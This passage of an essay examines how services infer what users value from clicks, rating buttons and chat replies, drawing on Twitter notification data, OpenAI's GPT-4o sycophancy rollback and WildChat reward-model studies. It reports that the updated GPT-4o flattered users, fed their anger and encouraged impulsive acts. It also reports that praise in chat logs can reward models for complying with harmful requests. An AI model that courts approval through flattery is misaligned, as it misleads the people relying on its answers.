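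A service can use a clearer signal to work out what ambiguous clicks mean. In the thesis that also analyses temptation, Milli does this with notifications that Twitter sent to millions of users. Users could press a "See less often" button, and Milli assumes that nobody presses it on a notification they value. This assumption fixes what the button means, so the button can serve as the *anchor* for interpreting all the other signals. The economists' anchor instead fixes the reward of an action.

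As a simplified example, suppose people press the button on 2% of the notifications they don't want, and never on those they do. If they press it on 0.5% of the notifications they retweet, a quarter of the retweeted notifications were unwanted (0.5 divided by 2), so a retweet indicates a 75% chance that the notification was wanted.

The calculation goes wrong for clicks, because people often have to open a tweet before they can tell that they don't want it. Say they press the button on 1.4% of the notifications they click. Dividing by 2 suggests that 70% of these were unwanted, which would make a click a bad sign. But if people press the button on 4% of the unwanted notifications they have clicked, only 35% were unwanted, and a click is a good sign. Milli found a similar reversal in the real data:

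| What the user did | Chance of value, ignoring that people click before they judge | Chance of value in the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked the notification | 32% | 65% |
| Watched a video | 25% | 77% |
| Replied | 57% | 93% |
| Liked the tweet | 67% | 95% |
| Retweeted it | 72% | 96% |
| Stayed on it for over 20 seconds | 30% | 99% |
| Quoted it | 100% | 100% |

Before taking any signals into account, the model gives every notification a 50% chance of having value. An even simpler model, which assumes the signals are related only through value, estimated that chance at zero when the user clicked or watched a video, and at 2% when the user stayed on the tweet for over 20 seconds.

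The full model needs an estimate of how often people click on notifications they don't want. Milli estimated this from notifications that Twitter had sent at random, assuming that none of them had value. This assumption can't be exactly right, since some of them must have interested someone, and Milli recommends the method only for rough estimates.

The evidence that the model measures value is also weak. Milli judged it by whether the results made sense, for instance whether a like counted for more than a click. When an earlier version failed this test, the researchers added the link between clicking and the button, so the final results partly reflect the expectations used to test them. A value of 100% for quoting is suspicious, because people quote tweets to mock them as well as to recommend them. A better test would ask users directly whether they wanted the notifications, as the 2023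 study did with tweets.

### Thumbs-up ratings and the GPT-4o update

A rating button seems to avoid the ambiguity of a click, because people press it to give an opinion. OpenAI used such ratings to train an update of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. It completed the release on 25 April 2025 and began to reverse it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

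The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI found this signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users can also favour agreeable answers when they rate, and the company believes the update's combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Adding a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' ratings put the flattering answer 0.5 points ahead. With equal weights, the honest answer scores 0.5 points higher overall. If the ratings count three times as much as the main signal, the flattering answer scores 0.5 points higher, and training pushes the model towards flattery. OpenAI didn't publish the weights it used.

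OpenAI's checks missed the problem partly because they relied on the same kind of evidence. Before the release, a small number of users tried the new model, and OpenAI looked at their ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used it. The results were favourable, as would be expected if users rate flattering answers highly. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong. Its release process included no test for sycophancy.

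OpenAI said in its first post on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A user can rate an answer as soon as she has read it, before she knows whether its advice was any good.

This is OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI published no comparison with a version trained without the ratings. The incident is therefore better evidence that favourable user data can hide a serious problem than it is that thumbs-up ratings caused this one.

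### Learning from replies in chat logs

People who never press a rating button may still reply "that's wrong" or "can you label the axis?" Researchers can study such replies in WildChat, a public collection of one million ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share between April 2023 and May 2024, according to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026).

In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat. The model found no explicit feedback in 82% of them, negative feedback in 17% and positive feedback in 1%. Even if these categories reflected the quality of the answer perfectly, they would provide at most 0.74 bits of information about it per message on average, though the wording of a complaint can provide more.

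Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found far more feedback when they read conversations themselves. In 30 of the 34 WildChat conversations they sampled, the user's second message contained feedback. The sample is small, and they also count a rephrased request or a question about missing information as negative feedback. The amount of feedback researchers find in a log depends heavily on how they interpret ordinary conversation. When Liu, Zhang and Choi asked a language model to find the feedback in full conversations, the model found only 36% of it, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

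Peng and colleagues trained a useful reward model on about 186,000 answers without asking anyone to compare answers. To get enough positive examples, they treated relevant follow-up questions as a sign of satisfaction. They also gave a positive label to some neutral exchanges that came close to a positive one on the same topic. Almost 30% of the data ended up with positive labels, although only 1% of messages contained explicit praise. Most of the positive labels therefore depend on the assumption that people who keep asking questions are satisfied, when they might instead be confused.

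On a hard test that penalises judging by style, their larger model was right 70% of the time, compared with 63% for the best conventional reward model they tested. On another standard test, it scored 86%, while the best conventional model scored 95%. Drawing the same amount of data from ten times as many users consistently improved the reward model. This suggests that data from a broad sample of users is more useful than the same amount from a few heavy users.

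Complaints are especially misleading when the model was right to refuse a request. Peng and colleagues used a language model to find 572 such complaints, about 0.3% of the data, and corrected their labels. With this correction, the smaller reward model scored a proper refusal higher 90.4% of the time, compared with 28.5% without it. But the correction also reduced accuracy from 97% to 72% on harmless requests that deserve an answer. The users' replies didn't show which refusals were right, so that judgement had to come from another source.

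Praise can mislead in the same way. Liu and colleagues found that the messages that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than random ones. When they read these messages, they saw users praising the model for not refusing inappropriate requests. In data from a site where people test chatbots, some users praised the model to encourage it to do harmful things. A system that learned to repeat whatever earned praise would learn to comply with such requests.

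Liu and colleagues found that knowing what a user disliked about an answer often helped no more than having a better model answer the question again. They had a stronger model rewrite answers that users had criticised, once using the complaint and once from the original request alone. A reward model that was also given the complaint scored the version based on it higher only 48% of the time, so the complaint added nothing by this measure. Training on the content of complaints helped with short questions written by researchers, but not with longer and more complex requests.

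### What a question or a change of circumstances adds

Recorded behaviour has a clear advantage over survey answers because people can say they want serious journalism without spending an evening reading it. Records also cover millions of people over many years, more than any survey could. But what people do depends on what a service showed them, their habits and their beliefs as well as what they want, and a longer record doesn't separate these influences.

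A service can reduce the effect of its own choices on its data by showing some items at random. If an algorithm shows someone only angry political tweets, her clicks reveal which of those she finds most interesting, but not how much gardening tweets would interest her. Showing random items can reveal this, though they will be less useful to her on average. Analysts can also learn more by comparing people in different situations. Rawat and Rust cite a 2024 result by Yao and colleagues that observing experts who plan over different horizons can reveal both their rewards and their patience, which analysts otherwise have to assume.

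Direct questions are most useful where habit and considered preference may differ. Milli and colleagues note that services rarely have such answers, so clicks will remain the main source of data. But a service can ask about a small sample of items, learn how well each kind of engagement predicts the answers, and use that to interpret engagement with the rest. An earlier method by Milli and others counts passive engagement only to the extent that it agrees with stated preferences. Agarwal and colleagues (2024) instead look at whether people return to the service later, which may reflect a more considered judgement than a click.

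A single conversation can reveal a person's beliefs, which a repair log can't. If the bus manager says he thinks the monthly risk of a breakdown is 4%, the analyst can infer that a breakdown costs him $2,500 rather than $5,000. The analyst could then test this inference by showing him the true figure of 2%. If it is right, he should start keeping his engines longer.
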